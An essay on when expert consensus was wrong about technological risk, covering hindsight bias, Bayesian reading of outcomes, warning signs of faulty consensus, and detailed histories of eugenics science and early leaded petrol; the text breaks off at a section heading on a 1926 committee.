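# When experts were wrong about the risks and benefits of technology, and what warning signs there were

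## What it means for experts to be wrong about a risk

Governments, courts and the public depend on scientists and engineers to tell them which technologies are safe. Several times since 1900, those experts have largely agreed and been badly wrong, or at least been accused of it. Commentators cite the scientific support for eugenics, reassurance about lead in petrol, early forecasts for nuclear power, fears about recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) and preparations for the year 2000 computer problem. Both sides of the debate about artificial intelligence now cite the same cases.

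Experts can underestimate a risk or overestimate it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, yet a century later the agency still expected many thousands of Europeans to die of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos dust. In 1976 the leading American influenza experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, but the epidemic never came, as Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

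A missed danger is a real hazard that the prevailing expert view judged absent or negligible, as with asbestos. A false alarm is a hazard that the prevailing expert view took seriously but that proved absent or far smaller than expected, as with swine flu. Both definitions depend on the prevailing view, so a lone scientist with a groundless scare has not produced a false alarm in this sense. Often, most specialists recognise a danger while ministers do nothing, and that failure is political. The European Environment Agency found misplaced certainty about the absence of harm in most of its cases, but it thought that a lack of political will had mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

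### Whose agreement?

Here, expert consensus means wide but not necessarily complete agreement among the people who study a question for a living. Some philosophers require unanimity, but Boaz Miller replies in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that it hardly ever occurs. A few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, and it would be odd to conclude that the field has no consensus. It also matters why people agree. Miller's later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes a distinction between people who reach a view by shared standards of evidence and people who happen to give the same answer for unrelated reasons, as survey respondents may.

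Elite consensus means agreement among officials, professional bodies, courts, funders and the press. It can be wider and firmer than the agreement among specialists, sometimes because the specialists hide their disagreements. Miller gives the example of the US National Academy of Sciences' 1956 report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Leading geneticists disagreed seriously about which doses were safe, but they drafted the report as a consensus statement, which would have made the field look settled to an official who read it. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves, and they believed that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

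Experts also seem to have agreed less about swine flu than the vote suggests. One member of the government's vaccine advisory committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The minutes show no real discussion of the idea. Many of the scientists President Ford consulted felt that he had already made up his mind. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. Hansen and Tickner conclude that officials should have aired dissenting opinions before deciding. If the specialists were divided and only the officials were sure, a historian who writes that "the experts were wrong" blames the science for a failure in how it was turned into policy.

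### Four kinds of error

An expert can be wrong about a fact. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer. Further research resolved the question, and scientists now generally agree that saccharin does not cause bladder cancer in humans.

An expert can also be wrong about a probability. The influenza specialists of 1976 had reasons for concern. New strains tended to appear at a low level late in one season and spread widely in the next. One theory held that major epidemics came every eleven years, which pointed to 1977. Another held that virulent strains returned after sixty or seventy years, which suggested that the 1918 strain was due. Every previous new strain had been followed by a major epidemic. None of this made an epidemic certain, and it is much harder to judge whether the specialists put the chance too high than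 whether saccharin causes cancer.

Experts can also fail to consider a risk at all. Many of the scientists who met President Ford in 1976 thought the swine flu vaccine was safe and saw little to lose. By mid-December, the Center for Disease Control had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The rate was one case in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people and less than one in a million among the unvaccinated. The agency suspended the programme. The European Environment Agency calls the condition behind such surprises "ignorance", meaning that people do not know what to ask about. It distinguishes this from uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is. Before 1974, chemists and regulators were ignorant in this sense about CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases later found to destroy the ozone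 layer.

Measurement can expose a factual error, but not an error about what it is acceptable to do to people. Even a eugenicist who understood heredity perfectly would have had no scientific justification for sterilising anyone against their will. Decisions about technology involve ethical as well as scientific choices, and the European Environment Agency holds that these concern everybody, not only experts and politicians. Agreement among experts therefore deserves much less deference on an ethical question than on a factual one, such as the result of an experiment on rats.

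### What one outcome shows about a probability

A single outcome almost never refutes a probability. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked who could disprove a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, and answered that only an estimate of 100% is definitely mistaken. An outcome can still favour one forecaster over another, and it is easy to calculate by how much.

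Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a dam failing this decade at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 5, and the dam fails. The second engineer gave the failure 20 times the probability that the first did (0.20 ÷ 0.01 = 20). This figure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one claim is true than if the other is. Under Bayes's rule, an observer multiplies their prior odds by this ratio. If the observer assumes that one of the two engineers is right and gives the second a 10% chance, the prior odds are 1 to 9. After the failure, the odds are 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. If the dam holds instead, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81, and the probability falls only from 10% to about 8%.

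| Belief in the 1-in-5 forecast beforehand | If the dam fails | If the dam holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 69% | 8% |
| 50% | 95% | 45% |

One failure greatly strengthens the case for the rival forecast, but it does not disprove the forecast of 1 in 100. An engineer who makes a hundred such forecasts, all of them sound, should expect about one of the dams to fail. About fourteen similar dams would have to hold to cancel the effect of one failure, so a person who exaggerates a rare danger can go on doing so for a long time before the evidence counts against them.

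Courts face the same problem when they judge a decision by its result. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, begins with a police officer who shot a driver as the man reached into his coat. The driver had no weapon. A majority of the appeal judges held that this fact was irrelevant to whether the officer had acted reasonably, and three judges dissented. The essay's argument supports the dissenters because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, which makes a bad outcome some evidence of a bad decision. However, a single outcome cannot support conclusions as firm as those from a large sample.

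The absence of a swine flu epidemic is very weak evidence that experts were wrong about the risk. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for the vaccination programme, and the influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented a loss of that size, then, ignoring side effects, the programme was worth its price at any probability of an epidemic above about 3.5%. The fact that no epidemic came does not show that the probability was lower than that. Hansen and Tickner count the episode as a false alarm, but add that even with hindsight it is not at all obvious that the decision was wrong.

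### Hindsight bias

People find this kind of reasoning hard once they know the outcome, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff ran the first direct experiments on it. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence presenting one of the endings as true, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, the estimated probability of a British victory was 34% among students who read only the passage and 57% among those who also read that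 the British had won.

In the same experiment, the students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was. Those who believed that the British had won rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.8 out of 7 on average, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Knowing the outcome changed which facts looked important, so anyone who searches a past disaster for warning signs will find some. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

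Hindsight bias can make an ordinary judgement look like negligence. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, had 76 Stanford undergraduates consider whether a city should pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator who could prevent a $1 million flood. The operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Of the students who judged the matter beforehand, 24% wanted the operator, while 57% of those who heard nearly the same evidence as a lawsuit after a flood held the city liable for not having hired one. For some of the second group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no difference.

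The size of the effect is still uncertain. Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's original design have had mixed results. FORRT, an open-science group, lists three in its entry on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. One, from 2021, succeeded, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). The other two failed, though they may be reports of the same Brazilian study. In the fuller report, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people, found no significant difference and put the pooled effect at 0.12 standard deviations. However, the wider literature, which Roese and Vohs (2012) review in *Hindsight Bias*, includes more than 800 papers in many settings, so it would be surprising if the bias did not exist. For neutral events in short written passages, it may well be smaller than the early results suggested.

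Roese and Vohs also distinguish hindsight bias from ordinary learning. It is sensible to use what one now knows to plan the next step, but a mistake to use it to judge people who could not have known it. Expertise does not reliably prevent the bias. The remedy with the best record is having people explain how things could have gone differently. Physicians who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less of the bias, but still some. In the swine flu case, if the virus had come back and killed on the scale of 1918, historians would probably describe the president's haste as resolve.

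### The prevention problem

When people act on a warning, they may remove the evidence that would have shown it was right. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, react in the body to form nitrosamines, known carcinogens. The US Department of Agriculture did not ban nitrites, because they also prevent botulism, but it required producers to use less and to add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of its monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines. Two critics of regulation later called the affair one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times", while Hansen and Tickner see competent management of a real risk. The absence of detectable nitrosamines in the bacon is consistent with both views, so it doesn't show which is right.

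People whose warnings were wrong can also say that the disaster did not come because people listened. The claim needs independent support, such as evidence from places that took no precautions or direct evidence of the hazard before anyone acted. The nitrosamines were measurable, which supports the warning but does not show how many cancers the new rules prevented. Vaccination cannot explain the absence of swine flu, because only about 40 million of 200 million Americans had the vaccine and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

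### The selection problem

All the case studies in the European Environment Agency's 2001 report were missed dangers. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged, a gap the agency acknowledged in its second volume. The gap matters because a list of failures alone cannot show that a sign predicts failure. Suppose that in nine out of ten missed dangers, the people who vouched for the product also sold it. If the same is true of nine out of ten products that really were safe, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sign is worthless. If it is true of three in ten safe products, the ratio is 3, and a reader who began by thinking that one assurance of safety in ten is false should raise that estimate to one in four when the assurance comes from the seller.

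Choosing cases because they failed also weakens the evidence in the dam example. Among a hundred forecasts of a 1 in 100 risk, the chance of at least one failure is 63% if every forecast was sound, and close to 100% if the true risk was 1 in 5 each time. Finding a failure among them therefore favours the higher estimate by a factor of only about 1.6, compared with 20 for a failure at a dam chosen in advance.

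Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap by collecting 88 alleged cases of over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met this definition: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the underlying study had used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. In addition, all 88 were cases that somebody had already called a false alarm or over-regulation, and most came from a small number of publications. Four in 88 is therefore the share of those allegations that met a strict definition, not the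 rate at which experts raise false alarms.

### Seven warning signs

A warning sign here is something about how a consensus formed that people could see at the time and that is said to make error more likely. Philosophers and historians have proposed fuller tests of when a consensus deserves trust. The seven signs below are written as questions to ask about every case, including those in which the experts were right. A "yes" means the sign is present.

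- Interested assessor: do those who judge the risk gain from one answer?
- Penalised dissent: do people who disagree lose funds, posts or a hearing, or does someone withhold their findings?
- Narrow panel: do those who formed the view share a field, an employer or a social position, with a relevant discipline missing?
- Single line of evidence: does the view rest on one method or one source of data?
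- Dropped caveats: does the claim grow more certain as it passes from specialists to officials and the public?
- No test against outcomes: do the experts lack quick or clear feedback on whether they are right?
- Vague quantity: does the thing they are judging lack an agreed definition or measure?

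## Eugenics: scientific support and its critics, 1900 to 1939

Eugenics was the attempt to improve the hereditary quality of a population by influencing who had children. The English polymath Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. In 1900 biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity in peas, and many eugenicists came to believe that Mendel had found the laws they needed. What followed was cruel, but historians disagree about whether a scientific consensus supported it.

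### What eugenicists claimed

The main target was "feeblemindedness", a now-discarded label for people whom doctors and officials considered mentally deficient. Many eugenicists believed the condition was recessive, meaning that a person has it only after inheriting a defective copy of a gene from each parent. Someone with one defective copy, called a carrier, seems normal but can pass it on. American eugenicists explained pauperism, alcoholism and crime in much the same way. Their leader, Charles Davenport, even attributed love of the sea in naval families to a single recessive gene, as Allen (2011) recounts in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*.

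Eugenicists also believed that the population was deteriorating because people with undesirable traits were having more children than the professional classes. In 1929 a British government committee reported that the number of "defectives" had almost doubled in two decades. *The Science of Life*, a popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, cited the increase as proof of a "pressing need" for eugenic measures. The counts could not show that the population was deteriorating, because Parliament had passed the Mental Deficiency Act in 1913, between the two counts, and officials find more cases once they have a duty to look for them.

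Eugenicists proposed keeping such people in institutions during their childbearing years (segregation) or sterilising them. Davenport predicted in 1912 that after one generation of segregation "the crop of defectives will be reduced to practically nothing" (quoted in Paul, 2001, *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*).

### How the Eugenics Record Office gathered its evidence

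Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910, with money from the Harriman family. The Carnegie Institution of Washington later took over the funding. The office mailed questionnaires to college students and sent field workers to visit families, then drew up pedigrees, family trees that show who had which trait.

Few families had medical records, so the field workers relied on gossip and their own impressions. In 1916 one of them, Anna Wendt Finlayson, published a study of the Dack family of Pennsylvania. She described William Dack, who had been dead for almost fifty years, as "a peculiar, silly old fellow who drank a good deal", based on what a few elderly neighbours remembered. The office turned descriptions like this into pedigrees and looked for Mendel's ratios in them.

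David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London criticized the American work on feeblemindedness in detail in 1913. When two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, the investigators assumed that both were carriers, then searched the descriptions of older relatives for anything that sounded like feeblemindedness. Some case descriptions did not match the tables. Heron also found that some of the data covered only families with at least one affected child. Mendel's rules predict that a quarter of the children of two carriers will have a recessive trait. But if an investigator counts only families with four children and at least one affected child, at least a quarter of the children counted must be affected, whatever the cause.

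Pedigrees also cannot separate heredity from shared surroundings. In 1916 Davenport published family trees that appeared to show that pellagra was inherited. The disease is caused by a lack of niacin in the diet, and it ran in families because relatives ate the same food.

Much of the later argument about feeblemindedness went back to family studies that the psychologist Henry Goddard published between 1910 and 1914, including a very popular book about a New Jersey family he called the Kallikaks. Goddard concluded that the condition was recessive, and the Harvard geneticist Edward East repeated this conclusion in 1917. Reginald Punnett, professor of genetics at Cambridge, relied on East later that year, and in 1924 the statistician Ronald Fisher relied on Punnett and on Goddard's own data. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) trace these borrowings in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*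 and add that later researchers found confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication in Goddard's work.

### How the claims became law

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, before the Record Office existed. The office influenced immigration policy more directly. In 1921 its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, asked prisons for the nationalities of their inmates and compared each group's share of prisoners with its share of the population. He told a committee of Congress that southern and eastern Europeans were over-represented and had a greater inherited tendency to crime.

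In 1924, Joseph Gilman of the University of Pittsburgh showed that Laughlin's analysis of immigrants in prison was weak. Laughlin had compared prisoners in 1921 with a census from 1910, although immigration had risen in between, and he had ignored age and sex. Prisons held twelve times as many men as women, and immigrant groups included more men. If a group is 60% male, and its men and women are imprisoned at the same rates as other men and women, it will still appear in prison about 17% more often than its share of the population would predict. Congress nevertheless passed severe limits on immigration from southern and eastern Europe in 1924.

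Virginia passed a law in 1924 that allowed the forcible sterilisation of people in state institutions, and chose a young woman named Carrie Buck as the test case. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered cutting the Fallopian tubes, and concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The third generation he referred to was Buck's infant daughter, who later made the honour roll at school.

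American surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Germany passed its own law in July 1933, a few months after Hitler came to power, and surgeons there sterilised about 400,000.

### The arithmetic of selection

Even if feeblemindedness had been recessive, Davenport's promise would have been impossible to keep. Punnett published the calculation in 1917. Let q be the share of all copies of the gene that are defective. If people choose partners at random, q² of the population has the trait and 2q(1 − q) are carriers. If nobody with the trait has children, only carriers pass the defective copy on, and its frequency in the next generation is q(1 − q)/(1 − q²) = q/(1 + q). After n generations it is q/(1 + nq).

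If 1 person in 100 has the trait, the frequency of the defective copy, q, is 0.1. For the proportion of people with the trait to fall to 1 in 1,000, q must fall to about 0.032, which takes 22 generations. Reaching 1 in 10,000 takes 90 generations from the same starting point. Punnett started from East's estimate of 3 in 1,000 and calculated that reaching 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. The decline is slow because most of the defective copies are in carriers. People with the trait hold 10% of the defective copies when 1 person in 100 has it, and 1% when 1 in 10,000 has it.

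Fisher replied in 1924 that Punnett had asked the wrong question, because a eugenicist did not need to eliminate every case. On Punnett's own assumptions, cases would fall by 17.4% in the first generation and by more than 40% over three generations.

| Starting proportion with the trait | Fall after one generation | Fall after three generations | Generations needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
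| 1 in 100 | 17.4% | 41% | 22 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 39 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 17% | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 6% | 216 |

Fisher's algebra was correct. He also argued that sterilisation would reduce feeblemindedness faster than it would if people chose partners at random, because he believed that feebleminded people mostly married within the lowest social class. When people marry others like themselves, more of the defective copies of the gene are in people who have the trait and could be sterilised.

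However, the fall would be 17.4% only if 1 person in 100 had the trait and all of those affected stopped having children. With East's figure of 3 in 1,000, the fall is only 10%. Britain's Eugenics Society, which publicised the 17.4% figure, was asking only for voluntary sterilisation. If 1 person in 100 had the trait and a quarter of those affected had agreed, the fall would have been about 4.5%.

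Asylum doctors had evidence that could be used to test Fisher's model. If his assumptions held and 1 person in 100 was feebleminded, about 19% of feebleminded people should have had at least one feebleminded parent (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) reports that the psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold put the actual figure at about 5%. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, wrote that very few parents of the 2,500 residents of one asylum were certifiable. The recessive theory could still be right, since officials may have missed many affected parents, or affected people may have had few children, in which case sterilising them would have achieved little.

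### Why the calculation did not end support

This mathematics implies that sterilisation would not appreciably reduce a rare trait but would reduce a common one, and eugenicists thought feeblemindedness was common. A once-standard account nevertheless held that the mathematics discredited eugenics. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* still says that the work of Hardy and Weinberg, on which Punnett's calculation rests, showed that sterilisation "would never appreciably reduce" mental deficiency.

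Paul, extending an argument she had made with Hamish Spencer, shows that the calculation changed few minds. Committed eugenicists stopped promising to eliminate feeblemindedness in a generation or two but kept supporting the same policies. Punnett himself concluded that eugenicists needed a way to find the carriers and restrict their reproduction too. The zoologist Herbert Jennings, who did much to explain the mathematics to the public, still wrote that "every case saved is a gain". Many advocates of sterilisation cared little whether feeblemindedness was hereditary, because they thought that feebleminded people made bad parents and that institutions were expensive.

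The dates are also evidence against the older account. Hardy and Weinberg published in 1908, and geneticists understood the consequences for eugenics by the early 1920s. Yet the Scandinavian countries, Germany and Japan adopted compulsory sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940. Paul suggests that the Depression made sterilisation attractive because the state could save money by releasing people from institutions after the operation.

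The historian Nils Roll-Hansen disagrees, arguing that growing knowledge of heredity largely caused the decline of eugenic thinking in the 1940s and 1950s. Paul concedes that scientific findings can take a long time to affect practice, and that a historian who sets no time limit in advance can always find a delayed effect. Even on Roll-Hansen's account, the correction came after the sterilisations of the 1930s.

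### Did geneticists agree?

The essay *The Eugenics Movement* describes eugenics as mainstream science and says that every genetics textbook of the era advanced its case. There was at least one prominent exception. Thomas Hunt Morgan of Columbia University was the leading experimental geneticist in the United States, and his *Evolution and Genetics* (1925) called it "extravagant" to claim that a single gene caused feeblemindedness. He pointed out that families with long histories of crime and drink had lived in conditions that "might swamp a family of average persons". He thought social reform might deal with part of the trouble faster than selection.

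Among other American critics, the anthropologist Franz Boas objected in 1916 that eugenicists assumed traits were hereditary instead of finding out which ones were. In 1924 Jennings published a critique based partly on evidence against Laughlin that he had prepared for Congress. He argued that the same genes could produce very different results in different conditions, and that geneticists had long since abandoned the idea of one gene for each trait.

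In November 1927, six months after *Buck v. Bell*, the biologist Raymond Pearl complained in *The Biology of Superiority* that eugenicists presented class and race prejudice to the public in the name of genetics. He described an experiment in Maine in which average egg production fell even though breeders used only the best-laying hens for more than ten years. It rose only when the breeders chose hens by their offspring's performance. Pearl concluded that the idea that like produces like was a fallacy. He overstated this, since he himself reported that Galton had found positive correlations between relatives in physical measurements. But the experiment did show that choosing superior parents need not produce a superior population.

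Allen collected these criticisms to show that eugenics had informed opponents in its own day. His survey cannot show what share of geneticists they represented, because he was looking for critics. He found that the critics published little before 1925. Morgan resigned from a eugenic committee in 1915 in a private letter to Davenport. In 1923 the president of the Carnegie Institution asked Morgan, Pearl and other geneticists about the work at Cold Spring Harbor. They told him that most of it was second or third rate, but the institution kept funding the Record Office until the end of 1939. The public did not hear these opinions and assumed that geneticists approved of eugenics.

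A Harvard thesis by Thomas Matthew Morgan, *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics* (2024), goes further and argues that there was no faulty scientific consensus at all. It suggests that some geneticists kept quiet because they thought the cause was lost or feared offending their funders. It warns historians not to treat silence as complicity, which is fair, though a geneticist's silence doesn't show that he or she opposed eugenics either.

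British geneticists were openly divided. Punnett wrote in 1905 that "education is to man what manure is to the pea", meaning that education could not improve the next generation. Fisher supported eugenics all his life. Lancelot Hogben attacked its genetics in a 1931 book and criticised Fisher in particular. Lionel Penrose, a doctor, argued in 1934 that improving the environment was a better way to fight diseases such as tuberculosis than sterilising susceptible people. He then examined 1,280 cases of mental deficiency, and his 1938 report traced them to a complex mixture of genetic and environmental causes. J. B. S. Haldane, who sympathised with some forms of eugenics, warned in *Heredity and Politics* (1938) against "premature application of our rather scanty knowledge".

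Experts agreed more on some eugenic claims than on others. During the 1910s most geneticists accepted that feeblemindedness was mainly hereditary, and Aylward and McGuire write that almost all of them thought it was recessive. That was close to an expert consensus, although Heron and Boas had already challenged the evidence. Many, including some who criticised the science, also thought that feebleminded people should not have children. Even Morgan was willing to suppose that eliminating a few extreme disorders might improve the average. Experts agreed much less about compulsory sterilisation or whether whole nationalities were inferior. Naomi Oreskes's argument that eugenics never had a true scientific consensus therefore fits the policies better than it fits the early belief about heredity.

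### Britain, the United States and Germany

British eugenicists had the support of eminent scientists but failed to legalise sterilisation. In July 1931 the House of Commons rejected a bill for the voluntary sterilisation of "mental defectives" by 167 votes to 89. Labour members cast 130 of the votes against. Some opponents doubted that a person with a mental deficiency could knowingly consent. The Eugenics Society had also failed to win over the doctors who ran the asylums.

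In the United States, geneticists' testimony helped defend compulsory sterilisation in court, and after *Buck v. Bell* states no longer had to fear that the Supreme Court would strike down their sterilisation laws. In Germany, geneticists backed the 1933 sterilisation law, and the dictatorship had removed the opposition parties that might have voted it down.

Scientific criticism probably explains only part of the difference. Hogben's book came out in the same year as the British vote, but Morgan, Jennings and Pearl had published their criticisms earlier in the United States without stopping the laws there. Political opposition, doctors' resistance and the need to win a national vote seem to have mattered more. Left-wing politics alone does not explain the difference, because Sweden passed a sterilisation law in 1934 while Social Democrats were in office. The Catholic Church opposed eugenics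 from the outset and, according to Eugenics Archive, helped to block laws in much of Europe.

Paul warns against reading too much into such comparisons. There are only a few countries to compare, and they influenced one another. German eugenicists learned from Americans, who had learned from the British. People were also harmed in Britain, where the Act of 1913 allowed the authorities to indefinitely confine those labelled feebleminded.

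British geneticists as a group did little to stop any of this. William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, kept his distance from the Eugenics Society because he thought too close an alliance would endanger the young science. In 1934 the Genetical Society, with Haldane as its president, considered letting its committee comment publicly on questions of heredity. This would have allowed the committee to challenge Nazi claims about Jewish "blood". Haldane feared a split in the society, and members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five, Aylward and colleagues report.

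### The factual error and the moral one

Eugenicists treated a broad social label as a single hereditary condition and neglected the environment, a factual error that Penrose's research corrected. They also made the moral error of believing that the state could sterilise people for the good of the population.

Huntington's disease comes from a single gene, and one defective copy is enough to cause it. Morgan accepted in 1925 that it appeared to be dominant. If people with a defective copy had no children, the disease would almost disappear within a generation, but a government would still have no right to sterilise them by force.

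Knowing more genetics did not reliably protect people from the moral error. Fisher was one of the most important statisticians and geneticists of the century, yet in 1948, after the crimes of the Nazi regime were public, he wrote that the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock". The members of Parliament who asked in 1931 whether a patient could consent did not need genetics to see the problem. Paul thinks the main change was in values. In the 1920s most people took the mathematics of carriers as a reason to expand eugenics, but by the 1970s they gave more weight to individual rights and took it as proof that eugenics was futile.

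### Which warning signs people could see at the time

The clearest warning sign was that the key quantity, "feeblemindedness," was vague. A British writer, K. L. Kenrick, complained as early as 1914 that the term was too subjective to mean anything, and Morgan repeated in 1925 that nobody had satisfactorily defined where the condition began and ended. Another sign was the reliance on a single line of evidence. Heron's critique had exposed the weakness of the family studies by 1913, and anyone who followed Punnett's and Fisher's references could have seen that both depended on Goddard.

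The claims lost their caveats as they reached the public. In 1926 The Spectator reported Tredgold's belief that over 80% of mentally deficient people came from families with a history of nervous illness. The writer concluded that 80% of a feebleminded parent's descendants would also be affected, which does not follow. If, for example, 1 person in 100 were deficient and 1 in 10 came from such a family, Tredgold's figure would mean that about 8% of people from those families were deficient.

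Fisher's 17.4% had a similar history. During the campaign, the president of the Eugenics Society, Bernard Mallet, asked him for "something technical and rather difficult to understand" to impress doctors. The society made the figure central to a pamphlet in 1930. Its general secretary later learned that Fisher had meant the figure only as an academic calculation to correct opponents' use of Punnett, and the society dropped it from the next edition.

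Those who judged the evidence often had an interest in the answer. Laughlin collected the prison data and also presented it to Congress as an expert. During the First World War the Eugenics Society paid Fisher £100 a year for about a quarter of his working time. But such an interest did not always prevent honest criticism. Heron, also a keen eugenicist, exposed the flaws in the American work because he feared that it would discredit eugenics.

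Eugenicists also drew on a narrow range of experience. Those in Britain came largely from the professional middle class and rarely consulted the people they proposed to sterilise. Pearl remarked that eugenicists always seemed to mean "my kind of people" when they said "superior people". Penrose objected that statisticians were judging the causes of disease, although it was doctors who knew the patients.

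Nobody could check a forecast about the next generation until decades later. But doctors could have tested part of the theory immediately by asking how many patients had affected parents, as Tredgold's estimate shows.

Punishment of dissenters is the hardest warning sign to find, at least in Britain and the United States. Oscar Riddle, who joined Davenport's research station in 1913, publicly argued in 1928 that the environment mattered as much as genes, and he stayed at the station until 1945. Morgan and Pearl also kept their standing. Some geneticists may have feared for their funding, but many seem to have stayed silent by choice, to protect their science or to avoid a quarrel.

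## Leaded petrol: decades of expert reassurance

From the 1920s to the 1970s, most American petrol contained lead, and most medical authorities accepted the makers' assurance that it did the public no harm. They were wrong. Lead was already a well-known industrial poison, and several leading scientists had objected at the start. For about forty years, the companies that profited from leaded petrol paid for nearly all the research on its safety.

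### Why lead went into petrol

A petrol engine squeezes fuel and air together before a spark ignites them. Squeezing them harder gets more work out of the fuel, but with the petrol of the early 1920s it also caused knock, a hammering that could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, explained the problem in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). In December 1921 his laboratory found that a few grams of a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped the knock in a gallon of petrol for about one cent. General Motors put the fuel on sale in February 1923 as "Ethyl". The next year it formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey.

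Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, shows that the companies' later claim that there was no substitute for lead was false. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research under Kettering, had reported in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also reduced knock, and other countries already used alcohol blends. It is less clear whether any alternative would have been as cheap. Midgley had put the price of alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company cited reports of 10 to 20 cents.

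Doctors knew a good deal about lead by then. Alice Hamilton, the first woman on Harvard's faculty, had documented more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in a study of Illinois workers. In 1892, an Australian doctor had linked lead paint to the poisoning of ten children (Needleman and Gee, 2013, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General, who led the service, asked the companies about this, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, though he admitted that he had no experimental data.

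### The deaths of 1924

General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust from leaded petrol on animals. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that in September 1923 the company asked the bureau not to issue progress reports to the press, and that by August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation had asked for the right to approve any paper before publication, which the bureau granted.

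Five of the 49 workers in Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died in the last week of October 1924. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Men had also died at a DuPont plant and at General Motors' site in Dayton, Ohio, and counts of the total deaths across the three sites range from 11 to 19. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters. A year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

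The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger to the public seemed remote. Critics including Hamilton objected that, in its animal tests, the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. The companies made one reasonable point, which was that the dead men had handled the concentrated fluid, so their deaths did not show that exhaust from diluted petrol would harm people in the street.

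### The conference of 1925

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. He told attendees that the Public Health Service had no legal power over the sale of substances like tetraethyl lead, and had left the original research to the Bureau of Mines because it had no money to do the work itself. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that would conserve petroleum.

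Hamilton replied that a company might control conditions in a factory, but nobody could control them across a whole country. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the makers should have to prove the product harmless before selling it. In a speech that April, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

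In 1925, most of the public health specialists disagreed with them and wanted proof of harm before a ban. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that statistics from large cities gave no grounds for one. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of use should have been long enough for poisonings to appear. Few people knew that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. The majority relied on records that could not have revealed the effects of a slow poison.

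### The committee of 1926

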